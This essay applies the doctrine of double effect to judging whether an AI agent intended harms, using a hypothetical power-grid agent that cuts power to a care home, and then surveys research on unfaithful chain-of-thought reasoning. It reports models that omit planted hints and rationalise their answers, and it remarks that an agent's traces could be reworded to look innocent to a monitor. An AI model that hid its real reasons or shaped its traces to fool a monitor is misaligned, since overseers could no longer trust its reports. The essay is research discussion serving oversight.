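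The causal model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. The hit causes both the death and the stop. If the trolley were going to hit the man whatever the agent did, the five would be safe without the lever, so the agent intends the hit. If he were going to die in some other way, the five would still need the lever, so the agent does not intend his death.

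A second model omits the variable for the hit, so the death itself stops the trolley. In this model the agent does intend the death, because it could leave the lever alone if the death were already guaranteed. The events on the tracks and the agent's preferences are the same in both models.

Case B has the structure of the loop. The utilities can stay as they were in case A: the agent loses 5 units if the hospital goes dark, 1 for the harm at the care home and 0.1 for the effort of switching, and its only alternative is to do nothing. The outage causes the harm and also starts the reserve, which powers the hospital. In the notation of causal models:

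harm = outage; reserve = outage; hospital power = reserve

Cutting the supply scores −1.1, and doing nothing scores −5. The table gives the score for doing nothing if some of the results, and anything they cause, were going to happen regardless.

| Results that happen regardless | Score for doing nothing | At least as good as −1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| Outage | −1 | Yes |
| Harm alone | −6 | No |
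| Reserve starts | 0 | Yes |

If the outage were going to happen anyway, the agent would leave the switches alone and save 0.1 units, so it intends the outage. It also intends the reserve to start. But if only the harm were going to happen anyway, say because the care home's boiler had failed while its electricity stayed on, the reserve would not start and the hospital would go dark. Doing nothing would then score −6, so the agent would still use the switches. It therefore does not intend the harm.

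Grouping the harm with other outcomes does not make it part of the intention. Any group that removes the agent's motive must include the outage, the reserve or the hospital's power, and each of these removes the motive by itself. The harm is therefore superfluous to the group, and the definition excludes superfluous members.

Suppose the model has one variable for the outage and the harm together, "the residents suffer in the dark". If that were going to happen anyway, the reserve would start and doing nothing would score −1, so the agent intends it. This is the same calculation as in the table's row for the outage, with a different label.

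A strict monitor that always combined variables would reach the wrong verdict in case A, where the agent moves line 7 from one building to the other. If the monitor treats the hospital's gain and the care home's loss as a single variable, then doing nothing scores −1 once the transfer is secure, and the agent in A would count as intending the harm too. Noia (2017), in *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology*, describes a similar result in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, suggest that an agent intends every effect it wills as part of a plan, including those it merely tolerates. On that analysis, a doctor who sedates a dying patient and foresees an earlier death intends the death just as much as one who practises euthanasia.

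Separating the variables does not generally remove the harm from the intention of an agent that wants it for its own sake. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's variants of the trolley problem, the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. This gives the agent a reason to want him dead, and under their definition it intends both to kill him and to save the five. In the grid example, an agent in case B that gained 1 unit from the residents' suffering would likewise intend both the suffering and the start of the reserve, as would the agent in case A that gained from the harm. Redescription is a problem mainly for harms that come very close to being a means.

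Whether the definition counts an outcome as intended depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 units of utility to her, and studying lowers her utility by 1. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would stop studying, so the definition counts only the grades as intended, although she plainly wants the job too. The job becomes part of her intention once the model has a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment from the grades. An extra variable can therefore add an outcome to the intention as well as remove one, as it removes the death in the loop trolley case.

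### Two traces for the same plan

Someone who judges an agent from its trace has to choose the variables, and will probably take them from the nouns in the text. The original trace of case B mentions an outage, a supply and a reserve, but not residents, so a reader who models only what the trace mentions will treat the outage as separate from any suffering.

The effect is clearer if a sensor on the care home's main switchboard starts the reserve, and the same switchboard supplies the residents' rooms. While planning, the agent might write "the sensor must register an outage" or "the residents must lose power". Both are true, because the agent cannot trip the sensor without cutting power to the rooms. Either way, it sends the same command in order to power the hospital.

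The sentence about the sensor naturally suggests a model in which cutting the supply has two effects, a signal from the sensor and a loss of power in the rooms. Only the signal starts the reserve. If the signal were coming anyway, doing nothing would score 0, so the agent intends the signal. If the rooms were going to lose power anyway, because of a fault in the wiring beyond the switchboard, the sensor would register nothing and doing nothing would score −6. On this model the agent doesn't intend the residents to lose power, let alone suffer.

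A reader of the sentence about the residents would more naturally build a model in which the residents' loss of power, with all its consequences for them, starts the reserve. In that model, doing nothing scores −1 if the loss is secure, and the agent intends the loss.

Both models correctly predict the result of each action the agent could take. Cutting the supply darkens the rooms and gives the hospital power, while doing nothing leaves the rooms lit and the hospital dark. The models differ only in what they predict if something else darkened the rooms without affecting the switchboard. That doesn't happen that night, so a full log of the agent's commands and their results would fit both models.

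An engineer would rightly say that the model with the sensor describes the wiring more accurately. But if we choose between descriptions by accuracy, we will always choose the narrower one. The reserve strictly needs only the closing of a relay that the sensor's signal controls, not the signal itself. Bennett's bomber narrows the description of what he intends in the same way, from deaths to inoperative bodies, and then to a belief about them.

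The verdict would also depend on where an electrician put the sensor. McMahan considers the reply that the terror bomber must kill the civilians *as a means* of making them appear dead, and so intends the killing. A similar reply would work in the grid case if the sensor were in a resident's bedroom, because the loss of power in that room would cause the signal, but not if the sensor were on the switchboard. It is hard to believe that moving a sensor a few metres changes whether the agent has wronged the people upstairs.

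Noia calls this freedom to choose a description the redescription problem. Her example is a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine, which can be described as "administering morphine intravenously" or "killing the patient". People can choose the description that fits the verdict they already favour, and she accepts that the principle alone cannot then decide between the two descriptions. A monitor has less freedom to choose but is no better off, because the agent has usually chosen a description before the monitor starts reading.

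This problem arises even when the trace is accurate. Suppose the sentence about the sensor is perfectly faithful, so that the model's computation used the sensor's signal exactly as written and nothing else drove the command. The reader then knows for certain that the plan needed only something narrow. Foot's cavers may be sincere too. They probably did just want the man out of the way, and a faithful record of their thinking would include the dynamite, the hole and the rising water. In both cases, the reader still lacks a rule for getting from what the plan needed to the harm that came with it. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation, so it cannot supply that rule, and neither could a perfect record of the computation. An unfaithful trace would add a further problem.

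Completeness doesn't help either. If the residents' suffering made no difference to the agent's decision, the trace could be complete without mentioning them.

### What the agent can imagine

Perhaps the agent's own concepts determine which description is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest something like this for the loop trolley, where they say it is appropriate to treat the hit and the death as one variable if the agent "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him. A trace would at least be relevant evidence on that point, because it shows which concepts the agent used.

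Bennett discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A person may think of two effects only together, and never of producing one without the other. Even if he would have acted the same way had he expected only one of them, on Harman's view we shouldn't say that he intended that one and not the other, because he never distinguished them.

Bennett replies that this helps very little, because the distinction is so easy to make. The arsonist need only imagine events around the building running backwards, like a film, once the insurance company has paid. He doesn't have to think this possible. A passing thought is enough, and so is being asked Bennett's question about what he would have done.

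Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition concerns what the agent can imagine, whereas Harman's concerns the distinctions the agent actually made. The difference matters a great deal for a language model because it can write about almost any combination of events on request. It can describe an outage in which nobody suffers because the residents are away on a day trip, or because every room has its own battery. It can then describe the same plan as taking power from frail people to benefit the hospital.

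Under the condition about imagination, then, the variables stay separate and the harm is not intended. A functional test would probably give the same result, even if the model only produces sentences and imagines nothing. If the agent counts the residents' suffering as a loss of 1 unit, it will prefer an outage that hurts nobody to one that does, and to that extent it treats the outage and the suffering as different things. The condition also makes it too easy to excuse people. Anyone who can picture Bennett's film can picture a man blown to pieces and put back together, so the cavers would be excused after all.

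Harman's suggestion fits the reading of traces better, because it concerns one agent on one occasion. The trace of case B never considers an outage without suffering, but the agent may have distinguished the two without writing it down, so the trace does not establish that it thought of them as a lump. If asked afterwards whether it would still have cut the supply if no resident were going to suffer, the agent would say yes, but it might be making the distinction only because of the question. If asked to explain to the residents' families how it kept the hospital running, it might well say that it had to take away the residents' power. Both answers would be accurate, but they would show only which descriptions the model can produce, not which of them, if any, its plan contained when it cut the supply. Asking beforehand is no better, since on Bennett's account the question could narrow what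 the agent goes on to intend.

Harman's suggestion would also make the verdict depend on the wrong thing in a trace. Suppose an agent writes "an outage that hurt nobody would serve just as well" and then cuts the supply. On this suggestion, it doesn't intend the harm, because it has distinguished the outage from the residents' suffering. Another agent that cuts the supply without thinking separately about the suffering has no such defence. This result has some merit, since the first agent did at least notice the suffering. But a developer could get the first agent's verdict for every agent by instructing it to write down, before each step, the least that its plan requires, and the agents could obey without changing any of their commands.

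A monitor could ignore the agent's wording and choose the variables itself, treating the outage and the suffering as one because they are so close. In another passage that Black quotes, Wedgwood objects that outsiders cannot redescribe an intention in whatever way is convenient if there is an objective psychological truth about what the agent intends, and that without such a truth, it is unclear why intentions should matter morally as much as double effect requires. Black adds that an intention ascribed from outside no longer explains why the agent acted, which weakens its connection with the agency that makes someone answerable for an act.

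The objection rules out convenient narrowing as much as convenient widening, so an agent or its developer cannot appeal to it and still pick the most flattering description. But it depends on the psychological truth, if there is one, being precise enough to settle which description is right, and on the functional view of a model's intentions it may not be. If the agent in case B would behave the same whether its plan was about a sensor, a dark building or people without power, whoever applied the test would have to choose the variables and defend the choice on other grounds.

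## Answers to the closeness problem and what each asks of a trace

A monitor reading case B needs a rule for deciding whether the agent intended the residents' suffering, which it foresaw but did not strictly need. Defenders of double effect have proposed several. Some depend only on the proposal the agent settled on, some on how the harm fits into the structure of its plan, and others on what an informed observer would say the agent did. The more a rule relies on the agent's own proposal, the more a reader has to learn from the trace.

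### The strict view

The Catholic philosophers Finnis, Grisez and Boyle accept the narrow descriptions that other defenders of the doctrine find absurd. In *"Direct" and "Indirect"* (2001), they distinguish intended harms from accepted side effects, as is usual, but hold that people intend only what belongs to the proposal they adopt when they choose. Grisez wrote that in a craniotomy the surgeon's proposal "can be simply to alter the child's physical dimensions", so the child's death is not part of the proposal. He made a similar claim about a woman who shoots a rapist in the head to stop his attack.

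The best argument Finnis and colleagues make is about consistency. Critics call the craniotomy direct killing because the operation itself destroys the child's skull. Finnis and colleagues reply that a defender's blow can be just as destructive, and that Aquinas allowed such blows as long as the defender did not intend the death. Physical directness therefore can't show that someone intends a death. Their view also ties intention to what the agent chose, so outsiders can't attribute further intentions to the agent at will.

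The strict view's drawback is that it permits a great deal. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone follows instructions to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He says he intended to kill a mammal and that its being human was irrelevant to him. *What have I done?* (Chappell 2013) adds a concentration camp guard who says he only mixes two chemicals to keep his job. If these descriptions are acceptable, only proportionality will limit what people may do. Chappell points out that consequentialists wanted this all along, whereas the strict view's defenders are usually trying to defend absolute prohibitions. The theologian Jean Porter argues that Grisez's distinction between direct and indirect action departs from traditional Catholic moral theology, although Grisez uses its language.

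On the strict view, the agent in case B intends the outage and the start of the reserve, but not the residents' suffering. The agent may still have acted wrongly, for instance if the hospital could have managed without the power.

To reach this verdict, a reader must know which steps the agent selected and what each was for. For Finnis and colleagues, an agent that wanted the residents to suffer would intend their suffering even if it wrote only about a sensor. But the reader knows the proposal mainly through the agent's words, so in practice the strict view requires more of the trace than the other answers do. If the trace left out a purpose, the reader could not infer it from facts about the building or the people in it.

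### Closeness as a matter of judgement

With Foot's appeal to closeness, we can use the doctrine to condemn the cavers even if they don't admit that they wanted anyone dead, but we still have to define "close". For the reasons Bennett gave, it can't mean that the harm is certain to follow or that causing it is the same act. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, explains that logical entailment fails too, because a crushed skull does not entail a death, so the surgeon would not count as intending the death.

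Chappell doubts that intentions spread outwards from the act at all. Suppose some people bury a time capsule for the inhabitants of 2350. They intend to put a tin in the ground and to tell the people of 2350 about their lives. They also know that they are providing possible loot for twenty-second-century thieves. They don't intend that, although it seems to lie between the two things they do intend.

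In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney (2006) accepts that nobody has defined closeness but argues that the ordinary concept of intention contains it anyway. His main example comes from Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress will surrender if its screens register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The attackers set off the bombs and kill the civilians, but the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, because the screens register only the explosions. Delaney thinks a rational agent who knowingly sets off a nuclear weapon over people cannot intend the explosion without also intending to kill them.

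Delaney considers two ways to describe the attackers' intentions. They might have a single complex intention, to explode the bombs and kill the civilians, or two intentions that they cannot separate. He prefers the second description. The killing is then an unwelcome end in itself, since it is not useful as a means to anything. That sounds odd, but he points out that people do say "I intend to do it, but I don't want to".

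One danger is what Delaney calls "backsolving", which means deciding first that an act is wrong and then classifying its bad effect as intended to get that result. The doctrine then could not explain why the act is wrong. Delaney denies that he does this, but a reader who relies on a feeling of closeness will find it hard to tell whether the feeling came from having already judged the act wrong.

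In case B, the verdict depends on how close the outage feels to the suffering. If the storm comes in January and the residents depend on electric heating, many people would say that nobody could knowingly intend the outage without intending the suffering. Few would say that about a ten-minute outage on a mild evening. The trace has to show that the outage was a step in the plan and that the agent understood what sort of building it was cutting off. Readers then have to judge the closeness themselves, and careful readers may disagree.

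Delaney's idea of targeting offers something more definite to look for in a trace. He imagines a pilot whose guidance system finds a weapons store by tracking the civilians near it, and compares him to fishermen who cast their nets over dolphins because tuna swim below. The pilot and the fishermen aim at the innocent without wanting to harm them. Delaney is also suspicious of a pilot who checks whether civilians have died in order to decide whether to bomb again. In the grid case, suppose the meters are down and the agent confirms the outage by listening for the residents' emergency calls. If it writes "no calls yet, so I will cut the second feed", it is using their distress to decide what to do. Delaney would have good reason to say that the agent intends the distress, even though the reserve would have started without that distress.

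### When the means already contains the harm

FitzPatrick wants to settle closeness by a principle rather than a feeling. He begins with Bennett's terror bomber, who claims to need only the appearance of death, and asks how the bomber plans to produce it. The bomber has no bombs that merely knock people out, so he plans to make the civilians look dead by killing them. Killing them is therefore one of his means. He might be just as happy if they miraculously survived, but this shows only that he doesn't want their deaths as an end. The same point counts against using a counterfactual test alone to show that a harm was not a means.

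The bomber could instead say that he intends only to hit people hard enough to leave them looking dead. The cavers could similarly reply that they do not blow the man up *by* killing him. FitzPatrick answers that a harm is too close to a means if the means constitutes the harm instead of merely causing it. The dynamite causes the man's body to explode, and his death consists in that explosion rather than being a separate event caused by it. By contrast, when someone diverts a trolley to save five people, its change of direction causes a death on the side track but does not constitute it. The principle applies only to agents who know that the means constitutes the harm.

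On this account, an area bomber who flattens a neighbourhood to kill one militant intends to destroy everyone in it, because destroying an area constitutes destroying its occupants. FitzPatrick compares this to erasing a computer file, which erases the text inside. By contrast, a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him, foreseeing that he will bleed to death the next day, intends the cut but not the death, which is a separate event.

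On this view, the agent in case B intends only part of the harm. The care home's outage constitutes the residents' loss of mains power, much as erasing the file constitutes the loss of its text, so the agent intends that they lose power. The cold, the falls in dark corridors and the fear are side effects because they come later, through further events. A resident on a mains-powered ventilator would be a borderline case, since the machine stops when the power does but she does not die at that instant. A monitor therefore has to specify the harm before judging whether the agent intended it. If losing power in a storm is a serious enough harm in itself, the agent in B fails the intention condition.

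The principle also applies to an agent that claims to need only a signal from the sensor on the switchboard. FitzPatrick could reply that the agent trips the sensor by cutting off the whole building, just as the area bomber kills the militant by destroying the whole area. On this view, if the agent could not switch off the sensor's circuit alone, it intended the building to lose its supply, and therefore intended the residents to lose theirs. The verdict would then stay the same even if the electrician moved the sensor.

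Case A is more awkward for FitzPatrick. The agent has no use for the care home's loss, but his area bomber has no use for the civilians either and still intends to destroy them. The agent in A may also intend the loss if connecting the line to the hospital and disconnecting it from the care home are one event, but need not if they are two. It would be strange if the agent's intention depended on whether the equipment had one lever or two.

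Delaney suspects that whether an explosion causes a death or constitutes it is only a matter of stipulation. FitzPatrick admits that he has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and thinks none is possible, but he replies that borderline cases don't prevent us from recognizing clear ones, just as dusk doesn't prevent us from telling day from night. That is a fair reply for the case of the cavers, but power cuts may produce many borderline cases.

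He also makes an exception for relations that exist by convention. Under a university's rules, an F may constitute losing eligibility for financial aid. A lecturer who gives a student a deserved F can intend the grade without intending the loss of aid, because other people made the rule. Similarly, if a power company's policy puts any building with an outage at the back of the queue for repairs, the agent in B need not intend that the care home go there.

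FitzPatrick's account requires less of a trace than the strict view does. The reader has to learn that the agent used the outage as a means and knew that the building was occupied. The trace in case B never mentions the residents, so evidence of that knowledge would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's instructions or the map it was using. Once both points are established, which harms the outage constitutes depends on facts about buildings and people, however the agent described it.

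### Whether the plan made use of the victims

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the closeness problem by asking whether the agent intended to involve the victims, rather than whether the agent intended the harm. In a 1989 paper that Fischer and colleagues quote, he defines direct agency as harming people at least partly by "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose". The victims' involvement must be what furthers the purpose, but the harm need not be useful. Agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement or if the involvement does not contribute to the harm. Quinn held that, other things being equal, violating someone's rights through direct agency needs a stronger justification than violating them through indirect agency.

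Quinn illustrated the difference with doctors who have too few resources to treat everyone. If they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, the others suffer because of the shortage. If they leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to study the disease, they use those patients. Quinn's rationale is that when serving someone else's goal would deprive people of their life, bodily integrity or freedom, they should serve it only voluntarily. This explains what is wrong with terror bombing whether the bomber says he needs the civilians to be dead or only to look dead, because he uses them either way.

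Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition classifies cases wrongly. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about music there. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Jack has no use for Sam's death, so his motives resemble the tactical bomber's. Quinn's definition still counts this as direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served his purpose and led to the harm.

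Quinn might require the harm to come from the very feature of the victim's involvement that was useful. Jack needed Sam out of the library, and the drive killed him, so Jack's agency would become indirect. But the terror bomber's agency would become indirect too, because he needs people only to look dead, and what harms them is actually dying. Quinn would then need to explain how closely the useful feature and the harm must be connected, which is the closeness problem again.

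They also question whether the distinction carries the moral weight Quinn gives it. In one of their cases, a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books, and some people ask Mary to carry it away without telling her what it is. In another, the people put the bomb on the table where she is working and leave. She dies in both cases. The people use her in the first and ignore her in the second, but ignoring her hardly seems easier to justify. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that Quinn's rationale would condemn some acts the doctrine is supposed to permit, because they can be done for the same reasons he finds objectionable.

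Case B is hard for Quinn because the reserve would start even if every resident were away. In a similar example from FitzPatrick, a bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from afar, will believe that many people have died. The population returns at the last minute and he bombs the city anyway. The people's presence contributes nothing to his plan, so on Quinn's definition his agency seems to be indirect. Likewise, the intentions of the agent in B would be no worse than those of the agent in A.

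Quinn could insist that the agent involves the residents in an outage, and that their outage starts the reserve. He said something similar about a bomber who persuades the enemy with explosions above a city, an instant before the explosions harm anyone below. Fischer and colleagues change that example so that an optical illusion, produced as the plane begins an irreversible bombing run, persuades the enemy before the bombs fall. If an illusion about the civilians is enough to involve them, the notion of involvement has no content.

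A reader who adopts Quinn's test should therefore look for signs that the plan depends on people. If the trace includes "the reserve starts only when the residents' heaters stop drawing power", the plan works partly through the residents' use of electricity, and the case for direct agency is much stronger. The reader also needs evidence that the agent foresaw the harm, at least on the reading of Quinn that FitzPatrick thinks most plausible. The trace doesn't have to show that the suffering was useful to the agent.

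### What anyone would say the agent did

Chappell argues that philosophers are wrong to treat an intention as a short speech that an agent makes to itself. Someone who understands guns and fires one at another person's head intends to kill, whatever he tells himself. Chappell holds that convention, a shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing, settles this. An agent can choose what to do but can't decide privately what doing it amounts to, just as a speaker can choose which sounds to make but not what they mean in English.

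The approach handles ordinary cases well. Chappell went for a bike ride knowing that it would slightly change the local health service's exercise statistics and that any phone calls would go unanswered. Chappell intended neither effect, though both were certain, but did intend to beat a personal best, which was unlikely. People who understand what a bike ride is can easily tell which of these were intended without a theory of closeness.

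Chappell also rejects the assumption that an act has just one intention. A single bike ride can be for exercise, fresh air and a look at a church hall. Showing that someone had one intention therefore does not show that they lacked another. This matters because traces often state a good aim clearly. The agent in case B intended to keep the hospital running, but that is no evidence that it did not also intend to deprive the residents of power.

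When conventions don't settle a case, Chappell says there may be no definite fact about what the agent intended. A more serious worry is that interpreters may judge whether an act is permissible before they judge what the agent intended. Chappell says that diverting the trolley involves no intention to kill because no competent interpreter would find one. But if interpreters find no such intention because they already approve of diverting the trolley, their interpretation can't serve as the doctrine's explanation of why diverting it is permissible. This is Delaney's worry about backsolving, applied to a whole community instead of a single philosopher.

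In case B, most people would probably say that the agent blacked out a care home to get power to a hospital. It is less clear whether they would add that it intended the residents to suffer. Chappell finds an intention to kill in the loop trolley case, though "on the whole" and with some hesitation, because hitting the man is part of the plan and hitting him means killing him. The outage in B is also part of the plan, but it is less closely connected with suffering than hitting the man is with killing him. There are also few settled ways of describing what software does to a power grid, so Chappell's approach may settle whether the agent intended the blackout but not whether it intended the distress.

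On this view, the trace is only one piece of evidence. Chappell describes two men running towards a woman, one to attack her and the other to pull her out of danger. Their movements look alike, so an observer needs to know more. What each man says about his aim is relevant but may be false. A reader of case B should treat the trace like such a statement and check it against the wiring, the agent's instructions and what the agent has done on other nights. The sentence "I am only sending a signal to the reserve" in the trace would not change what the agent did to the care home.

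### No settled answer

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions in a 2015 paper and concluded that they fall short. Stuchlik (2017) replied in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*. *The Closeness Problem* (2021), a chapter in a book that defends double effect, claims that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the versions of the objection, combines two of them into a dilemma, and argues that nobody has solved it. Because there is no consensus, whoever writes a monitor's instructions has to choose a rule and defend it.

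### Oblique intention in English law

A developer might borrow a definition from the courts. English law treats a result as directly intended if the defendant acted to bring it about, even if only as a means to something else. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, despite his good cause.

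The doctrine of oblique intention allows some foreseen side effects to count as intended. In a standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Their deaths do not help the insurance claim, but a jury may still find that the bomber intended them. The House of Lords set out the leading test in *R v Woollin* (1998). When a murder case depends on such foresight, the jury may find the necessary intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. The wording leaves open whether such foresight is itself a kind of intention or only allows the jury to find intention.

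Ashton sees a practical advantage in applying oblique intent to algorithms, because a court can find it without working out what the algorithm was aiming at. Algorithms that single-mindedly pursue one outcome are also more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it. The rule would also suit traces, because a reader would need to find only that the agent expected the harm. It is much easier to recognise a prediction like "it will go dark" than to tell whether the harm was a means.

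But the rule would treat cases A and B alike. (One power cut may not make death or serious injury virtually certain, so suppose the rule covers any serious distress.) Both agents are sure that the residents will suffer, so both would count as intending the suffering. For the same reason, the tactical bomber would count as intending the harm, as the terror bomber does. Double effect is meant to distinguish these agents, and it can't if certain foresight counts as intention.

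The rule could also favor agents that leave harms out of their traces. A monitor that looked only for acknowledged harms might flag the agent in A, which noticed the harm, and miss the agent in B, which used the outage but wrote nothing about the residents.

English lawyers have wanted exceptions to oblique intention. Ashton reports a proposal to protect a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. In the 1957 trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams, the judge accepted that a doctor who gives drugs solely to relieve pain does not commit murder, even if the drugs are likely to shorten the patient's life. To apply these exceptions, courts must again ask about the person's purpose, which oblique intention had allowed them to skip.

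### What could change each verdict

The answers differ in how easily someone could change the verdict on case B without changing the command that the agent sends.

| What the answer depends on | Answers | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's wording, as the reader's main evidence of its proposal | Strict view | A trace that gives a different account of the plan |
| The structure of the plan | Foot, Delaney, FitzPatrick, Quinn | Different wiring, or a plan that uses the residents in a different way |
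| Public facts about the act | Chappell, oblique intention | Different facts about the building, the likely harm or what the agent knew |

The boundaries between these answers are not sharp. Foot and Delaney also rely on a shared sense of what is close to what, and oblique intention depends partly on the agent's beliefs, because it requires that the agent foresaw the harm. But a developer who wanted an agent to look innocent would find it far easier to train the agent to write differently than to change a town's wiring. This is a reason to prefer an answer that does not depend mainly on wording, even if the strict view turns out to be the better account of human intention.

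### Whether intention bears on permissibility at all

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the search is a mistake if its purpose is to find out whether an act was permissible. Delaney explains her argument with two doctors who give terminally ill patients the same dose of morphine, each foreseeing that it will cause death. One wants to relieve pain, and the other enjoys watching people die. Thomson agrees that the second doctor is a bad person but denies that a doctor's intention affects whether giving the morphine is permissible.

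Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion by separating two uses of a moral principle. People can use it to decide what to do, or to criticise how someone else decided. An agent deciding what to do considers the patient, the pain and the likely effects of the drug, not its own intentions. Those intentions become relevant when someone assesses its reasoning afterwards.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the doctrine applies to types of act, and that such objections mistakenly assume it judges each particular act by the motives of the person who performs it. In the version Delaney quotes, an act of a given type is permissible if a sufficiently worthy end could justify it and someone could pursue that end in this way without intending anything illicit as a means. Bombing a munitions plant can pass this test even if the pilot is a sadist.

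Delaney finds this plausible but isn't sure that it captures the doctrine. He imagines a pilot who bombs the plant to help end the war, partly by disrupting the enemy's supplies and partly by killing civilians whose deaths will demoralise the enemy. FitzPatrick's version permits the raid because another pilot could have flown it solely to disrupt supplies. Delaney suspects that the first pilot's intention to kill civilians may matter to the morality of his conduct as well as to his character.

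On the version about types, a reader could judge both power-grid cases from a wiring diagram. In case A, rerouting line 7 is permissible if the benefit is large enough, because someone could do it to help the hospital without using the outage. This holds even for an agent that gained from the residents' suffering. In case B, anyone who cuts the supply to help the hospital has to use the outage as a means, so the act is impermissible if the outage is wrong to intend, regardless of what the trace contains.

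The trace would still help the town assess the agent, and that assessment may be what the town needs most. An agent that rerouted line 7 to help the hospital will leave the care home alone once the hospital has power, but one that gained from the residents' suffering might cut off their power again.

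## Whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the act

An agent that reroutes line 7 only to help the hospital and one that also gains from the residents' suffering send the same command, and they could write the same trace. The town can learn which agent it has from the trace only if the trace reflects what produced the command. Researchers have tested whether traces reflect what drives a model's answers on quiz questions, mathematics problems and loan applications, usually by influencing an answer and checking whether the trace mentions the influence.

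### Omitted purposes, false purposes and idle reasoning

Suppose the agent in case A does gain from the residents' suffering but mentions only the hospital in its trace. Every sentence in the trace is true, but the trace omits a purpose. Now suppose the agent could just as easily have rerouted a line serving an empty car park, and chose line 7 because of the residents. If it writes that it chose line 7 because that line was quicker to switch, it gives a false reason, and the trace is a rationalisation.

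The trace also fails if the model had settled on the command before it wrote anything and would have sent it regardless of what it wrote. The reasoning then has no effect on the act, though it may still be accurate, like the notes of Anscombe's detective.

One trace can have all of these faults, and they affect the intention condition differently. An omission makes an agent that intended a harm look as if it merely foresaw it. A false purpose can do the same, but it can also make an agent look worse than it is, for instance if the model takes the situation for fiction and writes as a villain would. A reader may learn nothing from idle reasoning beyond what the command already shows. Each fault needs its own kind of experiment, and most experiments so far test for omissions.

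### Planted hints

An experimenter can spot that a trace omits an influence only if they know the influence is there, and the easiest way to know is to plant it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes one of their designs, in which the prompt gave example questions whose correct answer was always (a), followed by a new multiple-choice question. The model would then construct a convoluted argument that the answer was (a) again. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. They also say that models almost never mention a hint's influence, even though they would often have answered differently without it.

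Turpin and colleagues compared sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, a design that doesn't require looking inside the model. The blogger nostalgebraist explains the logic in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). The feature changed the answers but never appeared in the traces, so it must have reached the answers by a route that the traces did not describe. This contradicts the naive picture, in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

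Models of that period very rarely acknowledged the biases that influenced their answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a manual review of 1,040 biased answers in which the models almost never mentioned the bias. Even when the prompt openly suggested an answer, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggestion only 4% of the time.

Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and this seems to help, though estimates vary widely. Chua and Evans (2025), as cited in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported a much lower rate for reasoning models, under 20% according to *From Decorative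 to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Much of the variation in how often a model acknowledges a hint comes from the type of hint. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, discussed in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the model acknowledged the hint 60% of the time when it was an expert's opinion, but never when it was code that revealed how a grader would check the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that such results were sensitive to small details of how the prompt presented the hint.

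Guessing can make models seem to omit a clue's influence from their reasoning more often than they do. In Anthropic's original design, researchers treated a model as having used the clue if it got a question wrong without the clue and right with it. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 multiple-choice questions with no clue. The model answered 52 wrongly the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's design would count a change like this as use of the clue if the second run had included one, even if the clue had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

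A monitor on the power grid therefore can't rely on a single rate of omission from these studies. But they do show that a model can write a coherent argument for its answer while leaving out something that changed the answer.

### Reasons that change with the question

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasons in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X was bigger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. They had filtered out pairs with ambiguous or tied answers, so answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

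Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. The same reasoning should have led to yes when the question was whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. It instead reasoned that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each version, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

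Arcuschin and colleagues compiled 4,834 such pairs and sampled 10 answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the version it usually got wrong was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

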